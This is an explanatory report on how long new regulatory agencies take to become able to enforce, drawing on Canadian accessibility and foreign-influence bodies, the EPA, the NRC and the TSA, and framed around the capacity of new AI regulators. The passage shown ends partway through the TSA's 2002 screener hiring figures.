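# How long new regulatory agencies take to become able to enforce, from the EPA to the EU AI Office

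## What does a new regulator need before it can enforce, and how is the time counted?

A regulatory agency is a public body that polices some private activity under powers that a legislature gives it. It usually writes detailed rules under a general law, inspects firms for compliance, investigates suspected breaches, and penalises firms that break the rules, most often with fines. Environmental agencies regulate factories, for example, and financial agencies regulate lenders. Since 2023 governments have also created agencies to oversee artificial intelligence (AI), and one objection to them is that AI changes faster than any government can build a regulator. Testing that objection requires knowing how long earlier agencies took to get from a law's passage to an order that a firm had to obey.

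On the day a legislature creates an agency, the agency has almost no *operational capacity*, meaning the staff, legal powers, systems and procedures it needs to do the work the law assigns to it. *Enforcement capacity* is the part of operational capacity that an agency needs to investigate firms, order them to change their conduct and penalise them. An agency can have a good deal of operational capacity but no enforcement capacity.

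### What has to be in place

In May 2024, a committee of Canada's House of Commons was examining a bill to create a public registry of people and organisations that act for foreign states to influence Canadian politics. A commissioner would run the registry and penalise those who failed to register. Officials expected the setup to take about a year, and Doug Shipley, an opposition MP, asked why it would take so much longer than starting a profitable business. Richard Bilodeau, a director general at the public safety department, replied that the government had to write and approve regulations, hire a commissioner and staff an office (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #109 for Public Safety and National Security*). It also had to assess the privacy risks of holding people's data, build an online platform to take in and publish registrations, and explain to the public who had to register.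 In another answer, also on openparliament.ca, Bilodeau added investigative capability to the list.

Those items amount to usable powers, staff and working systems. *Usable powers* are legal powers that are in force and that the agency may exercise now. An agency may get them years after the law that describes them is passed. The Government of Canada's *Accessible Canada Act* (2019), for example, obliges federal bodies and federally regulated firms, such as banks and telecommunications companies, to remove barriers to disabled people. It also provides for an Accessibility Commissioner who can inspect organisations, order them to produce documents and to comply, and fine them. The Act took effect in July 2019, but its first regulations came into force only in December 2021, according to the Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Towards a Barrier-Free Canada* (2023). The first commissioner, Michael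 Gottheil, took office on 9 May 2022 (Employment and Social Development Canada, *Historic appointment of Canada’s first Accessibility Commissioner*, 2022).

A new regulator also needs systems: databases, forms, a method for setting the size of a fine, and a way for the firm to respond. An agency can do much of its work without them but then be unable to complete an enforcement action. Gottheil's office was carrying out inspections by early 2023. The Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Advancing accessibility* (2025) shows that the office was still drafting templates for notices of violation and compliance orders in the year to March 2025.

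Bilodeau left out *credibility*, the belief among firms, courts and the public that an agency judges competently and will use its powers. An agency cannot schedule this in a project plan. Anton Boegman, the government's choice to run the foreign-influence registry, seems to have had credibility in mind when he told MPs in 2026 that he thought it essential to start enforcing promptly. "Citizens need to see this work in action," he said, according to a Parliament of Canada transcript.

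These four can arrive at different times and in any order. The Accessible Canada Act set out powers before there was a commissioner to use them. Most AI safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced AI models, have staff and tests but no power to compel a developer. The EU AI Office opened in 2024, before its powers to penalise AI developers came into force. Powers can also take effect in stages. *Order Fixing August 4, 2026 as the Day on Which Part 4* (2026), published in the Canada Gazette, set a start date for Canada's registry law but left out the provisions on influence over Indigenous governments, so people who lobby a band council for a foreign state do not yet have to register.

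### When the clock starts and stops

Six dates mark an agency's progress:

1. *Founding decision*: the law that creates the agency receives final approval, or a government orders the agency into being.
2. *Opening*: the agency starts work under its own name, with someone in charge.
3. *Usable powers*: the agency may lawfully use a given power on a firm. An agency with several powers can have several such dates.
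4. *First compulsory act*: the agency uses a power that a firm must by law obey, such as a formal request for information.
5. *First penalty*: the agency imposes its first fine or equivalent sanction on a firm.
6. *A penalty that survives challenge*: a firm contests a penalty and a court or tribunal upholds it.

In a hypothetical example, a legislature passes a law founding a Drone Safety Agency in January 2030. The agency opens in January 2031, and its rules come into force in July 2032. It issues a compulsory demand for flight records that September and fines an operator in March 2033. The operator appeals, and a court upholds the fine in March 2035. The agency's director could truthfully say that it fined a firm within eight months, counting from when its rules came into force, while an opponent could truthfully say that it took more than five years, counting from the founding law to the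 court ruling. The time from the founding law to the first fine is three years and two months.

The count should start at the decision to create the regulator if the question is whether it would be able to enforce in time, because the public also waits while the rules are written. Counting from when the regulator has usable powers suits the narrower purpose of judging what its managers did with them.

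The end date is harder to choose, since many cases never reach a penalty. Bilodeau described to MPs the steps in the registry bill. Someone who had forgotten to register would get a notice, register, and face no further action. Someone who had hidden an arrangement could face a fine and a notice of violation, which the commissioner would have to publish. The Federal Court could review both. The most serious cases would go to the police. An agency that secures compliance through friendly notices will show no penalties, and neither will one that is unable or afraid to impose them. The date of the first penalty does not distinguish between the two, which is a reason to look at the first compulsory act as well.

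### Inheriting, building and running a service

How quickly an agency can enforce depends heavily on where its people and laws come from. An *inherited agency* opens with staff, laws and cases from older bodies, as the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. An *agency built from scratch* must recruit most of its staff and write most of its procedures after its founding. Some agencies fall in between, such as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over existing laws and some examiners from other financial regulators but had to hire many of its staff.

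The Canadian bill of 2024 contained both kinds of task. Sébastien Aubertin-Giguère, who testified beside Bilodeau, said that its changes to the law on foreign-interference crimes would take effect 60 days after royal assent, the final approval of a Canadian law. Police and prosecutors to handle those crimes already existed, so only the new commissioner's regime needed the year.

New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation gives an idea of how quickly a small public body can hire staff. The government founded it on 1 March 2024, and by 16 August it had 63 people, according to the ministry's *Building up from establishment phase with a big job to do* (2024). More of them were on fixed-term contracts than in permanent jobs, and others were on loan or working as contractors. The ministry planned 91 permanent posts and expected to fill them over the following six months, which would bring it to full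 strength about a year after its founding. It reviews the quality of other agencies' rules and does not police firms, so it avoids most of the work on powers and penalties.

Running a service is also different from enforcing rules. The US Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created in November 2001, mostly screens airline passengers itself, so its readiness can be measured by counting trained staff and the checkpoints they cover. A regulator with the same headcount may still lack rules in force, evidence about the firms it regulates, or a procedure that a court would accept.

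### Two Canadian estimates, and what followed

In November 2018 James Van Raalte, the official who led the accessibility work at Canada's employment department, told MPs that a new organisation, Accessibility Standards Canada, would open the next summer. He said it would need about a year to hire staff and get everything in place, and would be "fully operational a year from this summer", meaning mid-2020 (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #123 for Human Resources, Skills and Social Development*). The organisation writes technical standards but does not enforce them.

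Accessibility Standards Canada opened close to schedule. The Act took effect on 11 July 2019, and the chief executive and board took office on 26 August, as Employment and Social Development Canada's *Government of Canada announces appointments to the Canadian Accessibility Standards Development Organization* (2019) had announced. Two weeks later it had 12 staff, most of them on loan from the employment department, according to the Government of Canada's briefing note *President Meeting with Philip Fawzi Rizcallah, Chief Executive Officer, Accessibility Standards Canada* (2019). It did not receive its own funding until December. Its *2019 to 2020 Departmental Results Report* recorded 25 employees at the end of March 2020, but the accounts in the same document show only seven full-time equivalents for the year.

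Accessibility Standards Canada was due to be fully operational by July 2020. That month, it was recruiting volunteers for its first two technical committees, which draft standards. Accessibility Standards Canada (2021) reported that the committees started work in the year to March 2021, while the pandemic delayed other plans. The final version of the employment standard, one of four subjects the board had picked in 2019, was published on 3 December 2024, according to the law firm Fasken's *New Standards and Proposed Requirements Under the Federal Accessible Canada Act* (2025).

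Van Raalte was nearly right if "operational" means having a leader, a staff and a budget. If it means having a finished employment standard, he was off by more than four years. The organisation's managers probably never meant the second, since their own target for a first group of standards was March 2025.

The wait was longer for the Accessibility Commissioner, who enforces the same Act. The office completed 426 inspections in the year to March 2025, but more than five and a half years after the Act took effect it had taken no enforcement action. It explained that organisations had consistently fixed problems once inspectors pointed them out. That may be true of the large firms and government bodies it inspected, but the office also found very low awareness and compliance among small private firms, which make up more than three-quarters of the organisations under the Act. The next annual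 report, the Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Promoting a barrier-free Canada* (2026), lists more than 250 further inspections and no penalties.

The estimate for the foreign-influence registry was further off. On 30 May 2024, officials said that setting up the registry after royal assent "could take up to a year" and that a year was the goal, according to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2024). MPs wanted it running before the federal election then due in October 2025. Royal assent came in June 2024. About 18 months later, on 3 January 2026, the government published draft regulations in the Canada Gazette, *Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Regulations* (2026), and noted that the law could not work without them. It proposed Boegman as commissioner on 13 March, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Anandasangaree names proposed Foreign Influence Transparency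 Commissioner* (2026), and made the final regulations on 22 June, also in the Canada Gazette. The law came into force on 4 August 2026, about 25 months after royal assent and more than double the estimate. People with existing arrangements then had until 3 October to register, according to the Government of Canada's *Registration and compliance*.

Sarah Teich, a lawyer who campaigned for the registry, blamed its delay on "political will" in Global News' *Canada still doesn’t have a foreign influence registry*, a few weeks before CTV News published *Long-delayed foreign influence registry coming in August*. The dates partly support her view. The remaining steps took seven months after the draft regulations came out, and the late ones were rules and an appointment, which depended more on ministers and Parliament than on engineers. But the dates don't settle the question, because slow work on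 the online platform could have delayed the start without showing up in them.

### What large reorganisations add

Inheriting staff also causes problems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied these problems while the government was merging 22 agencies and an estimated 170,000 employees into the Department of Homeland Security. GAO's *Results-Oriented Cultures* (2003) reported that productivity tends to fall just after a merger, because employees worry about their jobs and do not know whose procedures to follow. Key people also leave. In private-sector takeovers, over 40 percent of the acquired company's executives had left within a year and 75 percent within three. GAO's advice included a full-time team to manage the change, an early effort to keep the people the new body most needs, and a public timetable with several "Day Ones",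 each with a list of what must work by then.

GAO also said that successful major change initiatives "can often take at least 5 to 7 years", and noted that the US tax service was halfway through a modernisation expected to last ten. This figure describes how long a large organisation, public or private, takes to finish changing how it works, not how long a regulator takes to issue its first penalty. GAO offered it as general experience, without a set of cases behind it, and much of its other evidence came from interviews and writing on company mergers. An inherited agency can fine a firm in its first month, using the lawyers and case files it came with, and still spend years turning its parts into one organisation.

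### Limits of the comparison

Four American agencies, a handful of AI institutes and one European office are too few to give a reliable average, and they are not a random sample. People remember agencies that acted at once, grew enormous or became the subject of a long political fight. Agencies that opened late, did little and disappeared leave fewer records and are studied less, so a list of well-known cases probably makes new regulators look more decisive than they usually are. The Canadian bodies are obscure, which partly corrects for this bias, but they come from one country and are of interest here because officials happened to put a forecast on the record. They show that a one-year estimate can be badly wrong, but two cases are too few to tell us how often that happens.

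The tasks differ as well. Screening luggage, licensing a reactor, fining a bank and testing an AI model require different skills and different amounts of legal process, and an agency that was quick at one might have been slow at another. A single case can still show that a government can get from a law to a first penalty in a given time, at least for that task and with the staff and powers the agency started with.

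## How did the EPA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission start work at once?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, could act at once because both inherited a workforce and a rulebook. The EPA opened on 2 December 1970, and within ten days its head had formally warned three large cities that the government might sue them. The NRC opened on 19 January 1975 and took up reactor applications where its predecessor had left off. Both agencies also inherited habits and quarrels that took years to deal with.

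### Five months from plan to agency

President Nixon used an existing statute to create the EPA. It let a president regroup parts of the government by sending Congress a reorganisation plan, which took effect unless Congress vetoed it within 60 days. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, described the procedure in the EPA Alumni Association's *Interview with Bill Ruckelshaus and his former assistants* (2013). Nixon sent the plan on 9 July 1970, Congress did not veto it, and the agency opened just under five months after he sent it.

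Officials had done much of the planning before the EPA opened. A presidential advisory group on government organisation had recommended creating the agency. Douglas Costle, who had led the group's environmental work, then ran a small team that decided which programmes would move into the agency, whether it should have laboratories, and how to divide it into offices. Gary Baise, Ruckelshaus's chief of staff, thought this groundwork helped the agency start much faster than it otherwise would have.

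The plan brought together 15 programmes from five agencies, with 5,800 employees and a budget of $1.4 billion, according to EPA (1990). They included the government's work on air and water pollution, solid waste, pesticides and radiation. The Senate confirmed Ruckelshaus in a day. Headquarters was a building due for demolition, and managers had to rent a cinema to address their staff because no room was big enough. Baise mostly remembered chaos. Tens of thousands of people applied for jobs in the first few months, but the agency could start enforcing without new recruits because the people who tested rivers and dealt with polluters were already doing so in other departments.

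### Notices or lawsuits?

Ruckelshaus took office on 4 December. Seven days later he told a meeting of big-city mayors that the EPA was serving formal notices on Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland, according to *The Guardian*, an official history of the agency's first years (Williams, 1993). The notices gave the cities 180 days to stop breaking water quality standards. All three had fallen behind on earlier promises to stop polluting nearby rivers and lakes, mainly with badly treated sewage. Many cities were waiting for federal and state grants to pay most of the cost of new treatment plants. Federal money was scarce, but Ruckelshaus recalled that the law did not excuse cities from acting without it. Carl Stokes, the mayor of Cleveland, accused him of a political attack on cities run by Democrats.

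Later accounts disagree about what the EPA had done. Ruckelshaus (1988), in *Environmental Regulation*, wrote that "we filed suit" against the three cities, and in 2013 he remembered issuing an order. Williams described 180-day notices, and the EPA's 1990 press release also called them violation notices. The best evidence is a *Wall Street Journal* report from the time, which Wisman (1985) quotes in *EPA History (1970-1985)*. The newspaper reported that the cities had to halt the alleged violations within 180 days "or face a possible Federal suit". So the EPA had issued notices and had not yet sued. Ruckelshaus was writing more than 17 years afterwards, and he may have confused the notices with the court cases against companies that soon followed.

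A city that ignored its notice would have faced a lawsuit in which the government still had to prove its case. Because the notices were not binding orders, they fall just short of a first compulsory act, which matters for measuring speed. They also took little work to issue, because the federal water law already provided for them, the standards existed, and officials knew which cities were in breach. A new agency with no inherited programmes would have had to establish all of that first.

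### The old laws behind the early cases

The water law the EPA inherited was weak. It relied on standards for the quality of the water in rivers and lakes, and Charles Elkins, who helped set up the agency, recalled that it covered only interstate waters and gave the EPA no authority to write limits for each industry's discharges. That made it hard to prove that a particular company had broken the law, because if a dozen factories and a sewage works emptied into the same river, the government had to show which of them had made the water too dirty.

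The Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 avoided this problem. Congress had passed it largely to keep waterways open to shipping, but it also banned dumping refuse into navigable waters without a federal permit. Few factories had permits, and a company that dumped refuse without one was breaking the law whatever the condition of the river. Government lawyers read "refuse" very broadly, and Ruckelshaus later wrote that the agency had even treated hot water from power stations as refuse. The EPA also used the Act to start a system of discharge permits before Congress passed a modern water law in October 1972.

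In its first year the EPA referred 152 pollution cases to the Justice Department, most of them about water. The referrals show how quickly the staff could put cases together, but the EPA could not take polluters to court itself. It could only ask the Justice Department to prosecute, and the outcome then depended on that department's lawyers and a judge. Ruckelshaus knew the department well because he had run its civil division until he moved to the EPA. As a young state lawyer in Indiana in the 1960s, he had also toured polluted rivers with a public health official, collecting samples and photographs to use against the companies responsible.

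He chose targets he could pursue quickly. He began with gross water pollution because water standards had existed for years, while air standards were newer and dirty air was harder to trace to its causes. He also wanted to act early against large, well-known offenders because he thought this would establish the agency's credibility.

The EPA was able to act in December 1970 because of the laws and staff it inherited, but these don't explain why it chose to act, since its predecessors had the same 1899 Act and many of the same employees. Before 1970, according to Williams, companies had often agreed clean-up timetables with state officials and then ignored them, knowing that the states had neither the power nor the inclination to enforce them. The new agency had an administrator who wanted to sue, and public concern about pollution was at a peak. If Nixon had appointed someone more cautious,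 the same staff with the same laws might have spent the first year organising the agency instead.

### Armco and the White House

One of the EPA's first big industrial cases was against Armco Steel, which had a plant on the Houston Ship Channel in Texas. Williams reports that a federal judge ruled against the company in mid-September 1971, nine months after the EPA referred the case, so the referral came in about mid-December 1970, when the agency was two weeks old. Armco was discharging more than half a ton of toxic chemicals, mostly cyanides and phenols, into the channel every day, along with three to six tons of ammonia. The judge ordered it to stop all discharges, which threatened to close its Houston furnaces.

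William Verity, Armco's president, wrote to Nixon to complain. The company said that 300 workers would lose their jobs at once. One of Nixon's aides pressed John Quarles, the EPA's head of enforcement, to propose delaying the court order by 60 days so that the two sides could negotiate. Quarles telephoned the EPA's regional staff while another White House aide listened in. The staff said that Armco had planned the 300 layoffs before the EPA acted.

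The White House still wanted a compromise, which the EPA continued to refuse. Then the *Washington Star* revealed that Armco had contributed significantly to Nixon's election campaign. The embarrassed administration could no longer be seen to favour the company, and Armco agreed to install proven treatment technology that followed the EPA's guidelines. A congressional subcommittee still called the officials in to explain their actions.

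If the judge's order counts as equivalent to a penalty, the EPA had one against a major company about 14 months after Nixon sent his plan to Congress and nine and a half months after the agency opened. Few regulators built from scratch could match that. But the case also showed how little protection the agency had. The White House had assured Ruckelshaus that he controlled the EPA, but Nixon's staff still intervened on behalf of a company that had already lost in court. Quarles's telephone call helped the agency, as did a newspaper story that it could not have planned on.

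### What the EPA could not do quickly

The EPA never finished the reorganisation that created it. Ruckelshaus's advisers wanted to organise the agency by task, with offices for research, setting standards and enforcement, so that staff would not reduce air pollution by moving it into rivers. Ruckelshaus first kept separate offices for water, air, solid waste, pesticides and radiation, to avoid interrupting their work. In April 1971 he merged these five into two. The plan was then to abolish those two, but neither he nor his successors did. Williams says the agency lacked the time, resources and inclination while it was busy enforcing. Wisman wrote that it took several years to bring "relative order" to a staff used to four different sets of procedures.

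Pesticides were the worst case. The EPA took over employees from the Department of Agriculture whose job had been to promote pesticides, and others from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare whose job had been to regulate them. Ruckelshaus put them all in one building. The EPA also took over a legal fight over DDT, an insecticide that lasts for years in the environment and builds up in animals. In January 1971 a federal appeals court ordered Ruckelshaus to begin the process of cancelling DDT's approval and to consider suspending its use immediately.

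After a 60-day review, Ruckelshaus declined to suspend DDT. Williams attributes this partly to the former Agriculture staff, who advised him, as they had advised their old department, that DDT was not an imminent hazard. Ruckelshaus remembered choosing the slower process because he wanted a longer look at the evidence, and both explanations may be true. Seven months of hearings with 125 witnesses then ended in a ruling that DDT should stay on the market. The inherited staff may have slowed the decision, but in June 1972, a year and a half after the agency opened, Ruckelshaus overturned that ruling and banned almost all remaining uses of DDT on crops.

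Writing new rules was harder than continuing existing cases, though not always slower. The Clean Air Act of 1970, which Nixon signed on 31 December, required the EPA to set national limits on common pollutants in outdoor air within 120 days. The EPA issued limits for six pollutants or groups of pollutants on 30 April 1971, the day of the deadline. (Williams dates them to 1972, when the agency was ruling on the states' plans for meeting them.) Even for this new task, the EPA could start from reviews of the health evidence that federal scientists had already been publishing for states to use in setting their own standards.

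Ruckelshaus was struck by how little good science the EPA had to work with and by the near-total lack of economic analysis. When he returned as administrator in 1983 and reviewed the limit on airborne particles, he found that much of the health evidence for the new version came from the same studies as the 1971 standard. He meant this as a criticism, but it also suggests that waiting a few years in 1971 would not have produced a much better particle standard.

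The 1972 water law gave the EPA a bigger task. It shifted federal regulation from the condition of the river to the discharge from each pipe. Congress passed it over Nixon's veto on 18 October 1972 and gave the EPA one year to publish discharge limits for industry. The EPA missed the deadline. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and a court imposed a timetable. The agency published the first final limits in early 1974 and was still working on limits for other industries years later.

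| | Air quality standards | Industrial discharge limits |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Clean Air Act, 31 December 1970 | Federal water law, 18 October 1972 |
| Deadline for the EPA | 30 April 1971 | 18 October 1973 |
| When the EPA acted | 30 April 1971 | First final limits in early 1974, others over the following years |
| What it had to find out | How much of each pollutant harms people | What treatment each type of factory could achieve, and at what cost |

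The EPA had to make a judgement about six pollutants to set the air standards, but to set the discharge limits it had to learn how paper mills, steelworks, canneries and dozens of other industries worked, and what treatment equipment could achieve in each. The inspectors it inherited knew which rivers were dirty, but that did little to help it decide how clean a paper mill's waste water could reasonably be. Each industry also had a reason to fight its own limit in court.

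Even when the EPA published a standard on time, the air was not cleaned on schedule. The 1970 Act required a 90 percent cut in the main pollutants from car exhausts by 1975. Ruckelshaus refused the carmakers a one-year extension in 1972 after three weeks of hearings, but they won more time after he left, and he recalled that Congress eventually gave them until 1980. The EPA also proposed a surcharge on downtown parking in Los Angeles that would have reached $450 a space each year by 1976, but it backed down after a public outcry. Elkins recalled that by the later 1970s the agency was missing all the deadlines in its new programmes, and in hindsight he called those deadlines "laughable".

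### The NRC's hundred days

The NRC started even more smoothly than the EPA because nearly all of its staff came from one organisation, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Since 1954 the AEC had been responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, which critics compared to letting a fox guard a henhouse. By 1973 most of the industry agreed that the two jobs should be separate, partly because it hoped an independent regulator would issue licences faster.

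Nixon proposed the split in June 1973, and Congress took 16 months to agree on it. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened 100 days later, on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The White House spent much of that time choosing five commissioners, whom the Senate then had to confirm. The chairman, William Anders, was the only AEC commissioner to move to the NRC. Another member had been the AEC's chief lawyer, and a third had worked for the head of its regulatory staff.

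The new agency had about 2,000 full-time staff, nearly all from the AEC's regulatory side, according to *Three Mile Island* by Walker (2004), a historian of the NRC. They continued to license and inspect reactors. A power company that held an AEC licence on 18 January still had to obey its conditions the next day, so the NRC had usable powers from the day it opened.

### Twenty years of preparation

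The AEC had needed years to develop its radiation rules. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 and required two licences for each plant, one to build it and one to run it. The AEC published draft rules on radiation exposure in 1955, and they took effect in 1957, about three years after the law. They set maximum doses for workers and limited the general public to a tenth of those doses. A tighter version followed in January 1961, after a public controversy over radioactive fallout from weapons tests.

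The licensing procedure became more elaborate as reactors grew. AEC staff reviewed an application, and an independent committee of reactor experts then examined it. A board of one lawyer and two technical specialists held public hearings before the company could start building. The staff repeated much of the safety review before the plant could operate. The procedure was slow, but power companies, lawyers and judges knew how it worked.

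The staff was also overstretched for much of this period. As power companies rushed to order reactors, the regulators' workload rose by about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970 while their numbers rose by about 50 percent, according to a short history by the NRC. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. James Schlesinger, who became the AEC's chairman in 1971, enlarged the regulatory staff substantially and told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight its political battles. The NRC therefore inherited a staff that had only recently caught up with the industry's growth.

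Technical rules also took years. In 1971, experiments with a small model suggested that a reactor's emergency cooling system might fail when needed. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and issued temporary requirements that summer. Critics attacked the requirements as vague, and the AEC held 135 days of public hearings over a year and a half, producing a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes to the temporary one. When the NRC opened, it did not have to repeat that debate.

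### What the NRC did not inherit

The NRC did not inherit a good reputation from the AEC. Before the law passed, Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, had warned senators that the change would leave power with "the same people who have, in our judgment, performed quite badly". Anders tried to counter this view by promising to act as an umpire, and critics gave him the benefit of the doubt for a few months.

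The industry lost patience with the NRC first, complaining of slow decisions. It was furious in April 1975 when the NRC proposed to wait for more studies before ruling on whether companies could extract plutonium from used fuel. In November the NRC promised to speed up its review, and the critics then decided that it favoured the industry after all. One told a journalist that the NRC was the old AEC "only a lot cleverer". In January 1976 Robert Pollard, an engineer who had joined the AEC in 1969 and moved to the NRC with everyone else, resigned over reactor safety. Minutes later he recorded an interview about it, which CBS broadcast nationally in February. An internal inquiry concluded that the staff had considered his concerns and disagreed with them.

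The NRC did not inherit a clear chain of command either. In the AEC, the regulators had been one part of a larger organisation. The 1974 Act put five commissioners with equal votes above them, but did not say how the commissioners should manage the agency. The heads of the three main offices reported to an executive director, but could also go straight to the commissioners. The staff worked in several buildings in suburban Maryland, at least half an hour from the commissioners in central Washington. The NRC could still issue licences, but these problems mattered a great deal when a reactor failed.

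### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a valve stuck open at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the problem and cut the flow from the emergency cooling system to a trickle. About half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held and very little radiation escaped, but for several days officials publicly contradicted each other about the danger. NRC headquarters struggled to get reliable information from the plant.

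President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. It reported in October 1979 that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It also found that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

The NRC paid for a second inquiry and chose Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to lead it. More than 50 NRC professionals and 25 outside lawyers and consultants worked on it, taking about 270 sworn statements. Rogovin's report, issued in January 1980, was no less critical than the first. It found that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management rather than equipment, and that the NRC had "virtually ignored" operator training and the competence of the companies running the plants. Rogovin described the agency as "not so much badly managed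 as it is not managed at all". Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five-member commission but gave its chairman more authority in 1980.

Once the accident had forced the issue, the NRC changed many of its practices quickly:

- *1979*: It installed direct telephone lines from every operating plant to headquarters and created an office to collect and study reports of malfunctions. It also expanded a programme, begun in 1977, that stationed its own inspectors at plants.
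- *July 1979*: It started work on stronger rules for emergencies, including planning zones that reached about 10 miles from a plant for direct exposure to radiation and about 50 miles for contaminated food.
- *February 1980*: It ended a pause in which it had stopped letting new plants load fuel and run tests at low power.
- *August 1980*: It issued the emergency planning rule, 17 months after the accident, and refused to license new plants without a satisfactory plan. In the same month it granted its first full-power operating licence since the accident.

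The NRC also tightened the requirements for training and licensing reactor operators. Companies disliked many of the changes. EIRP (2026), an energy policy group, reports that plant owners thought regulators were perversely distracting them with the new operational standards. The NRC also could not force a state or county to take part in emergency planning, and in the 1980s New York State helped keep a finished plant on Long Island from operating by refusing to take part. It took the NRC until 1988 to respond with a rule allowing it to assess a plan written by the power company instead.

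### Did the NRC inherit its failings?

Ford's warning about "the same people" looks right in at least one respect. The AEC's engineers had long assumed that a reactor was most likely to lose its cooling water through a break in a large pipe. The NRC's staff, mostly the same engineers, kept that assumption despite the agency's new name and legal mandate. At Three Mile Island, the cause was a small mechanical fault that the operators made far worse, a kind of accident that neither agency had studied much.

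Other failings began with the NRC. The 1974 Act left the division of authority between commissioners and staff unclear. In 1977, when the NRC was two years old, a plant in Ohio had a malfunction similar to the later one at Three Mile Island, and the NRC did not make sure that operators of other plants learned from it.

The evidence on whether the NRC favoured the industry is mixed. Kemeny's finding that it sometimes did is serious, and matches critics' complaints since 1975. But the industry thought the NRC was too hard on it, and in January 1979, two months before the accident, the commissioners withdrew their full endorsement of the summary of a study that had made the risks of nuclear power look very small. An agency still devoted to promoting reactors would have had little reason to do so. Removing the AEC's legal duty to promote nuclear power probably made some difference, though less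 than its supporters had hoped.

The United States has never built a nuclear regulator from scratch to compare with the NRC, and one might not have done better. In the 1950s, the staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC considered a separate regulator and advised against it, mainly because they doubted it could recruit enough qualified people for purely regulatory work. An agency that refused to hire from the AEC in 1975 would have had to draw heavily on the power companies and reactor manufacturers, which had many of the same blind spots, or train its own engineers while dozens of plants were operating or under construction.

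Both agencies started quickly because they inherited existing staff, and some of the staff's old assumptions survived the move. At the EPA, the conflict over pesticides was visible from the start, because two groups with opposite missions had to share a building and a court was demanding a decision. Ruckelshaus had to choose between them within 18 months. The NRC's staff came from one organisation and mostly agreed about what could go wrong in a reactor, which made the start easier but left fewer people inside the agency to question the assumption about large pipes.

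## How did the Transportation Security Administration hire a workforce in one year, and what did the speed cost?

The EPA and the NRC each opened with thousands of experienced staff. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) started in November 2001 with 12, and Congress gave it one year to staff the security checkpoints at every commercial US airport with federal employees. It met the deadline. By the end of 2002 it had hired about 56,000 people to screen passengers and luggage, nearly all of them after mid-July. But the price of the main hiring contract rose sevenfold, and thousands of screeners started work before the agency had finished checking their backgrounds.

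Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines were responsible for screening, and most paid private security firms to do it. The work was monotonous and badly paid. *Aviation Security* (Dillingham, 2003), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that annual staff turnover exceeded 100 percent at most large airports. In 1987 tests, screeners missed 20 percent of the dangerous objects that federal agents tried to carry through checkpoints, and GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003) reports that results were no better in the 1990s.

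The *Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, which President Bush signed on 19 November 2001, made the federal government responsible for security screening at commercial airports. It required enough federal screeners at all these airports within a year of signing. The TSA also had until 31 December 2002 to install enough explosive-detection machines to screen all checked bags.

### Eight months of preparation

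The TSA took over aviation security from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 17 February 2002, and by July more than 1,000 former FAA employees had joined it. The Act also allowed the TSA to take over the airlines' contracts with private screening firms, so the existing screeners could keep the checkpoints open while the agency recruited their replacements.

The Act also let the TSA employ, pay and dismiss screeners "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which freed it from the normal federal hiring rules. The agency could buy goods and services under the FAA's own purchasing system as well.

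According to *Security Sweep*, a detailed account of the project in the magazine Government Executive, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta and his deputies decided that the TSA would meet the deadline whatever happened and that private companies would do most of the hiring. They also borrowed executives from companies such as FedEx. In early February 2002 the TSA asked the National Skills Standards Board, a little-known body connected to the Labor Department, to define the screener's job and design tests for it. The board's team finished in one month. Paul Squires, an industrial psychologist who worked on the project, said such work usually takes six months in the public sector.

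On 25 February the TSA gave the main recruitment contract to NCS Pearson, a company with test centres across the country, which proposed to hire 30,000 screeners in 32 weeks. The TSA had asked for bids before it knew how many screeners it needed, according to *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which absorbed the TSA in March 2003. The agency had told bidders to assume anything from 28,000 to more than 50,000 screeners. Later estimates ranged from 60,000 to 90,000, because officials were still arguing about the right mix of people and machines at each airport. NCS Pearson did not get a schedule of airports until 14 June, and could not start opening test centres until almost halfway through its contract.

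By 13 July, with four months left, the TSA had hired 2,475 of the 33,000 passenger screeners it then expected to need, according to an earlier testimony, *Aviation Security* (Dillingham, 2002). To finish on time, it would have to hire about 7,600 a month. The headcount understated the TSA's progress, because by July it had job tests, training materials, travelling instructors and an airport schedule, and so could hire very quickly. NCS Pearson found 129,000 qualified candidates in about 13 weeks, and at the peak that autumn the TSA was hiring about 5,000 screeners a week.

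### From application to checkpoint

Most applicants heard about the job through the media and applied on Monster.com, a recruitment website. NCS Pearson's staff, many of them retired federal personnel specialists, picked out promising candidates and invited them to a test centre, usually in a hotel near the airport. Candidates took tests of their English and their ability to recognise objects in X-ray images. They then had medical and physical tests, which included repeatedly lifting boxes of up to 40 pounds for as long as an hour. Those who also passed a drug test and an interview could get a job offer, which still depended on background checks.

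Government Executive published the numbers at each stage:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 1.7 million |
| Qualified on paper for full testing | 418,908 |
| Completed the tests | 328,051 |
| Passed | 129,120 |
| Accepted a job | 61,292 |
| Joined a reserve list for later vacancies | 66,219 |

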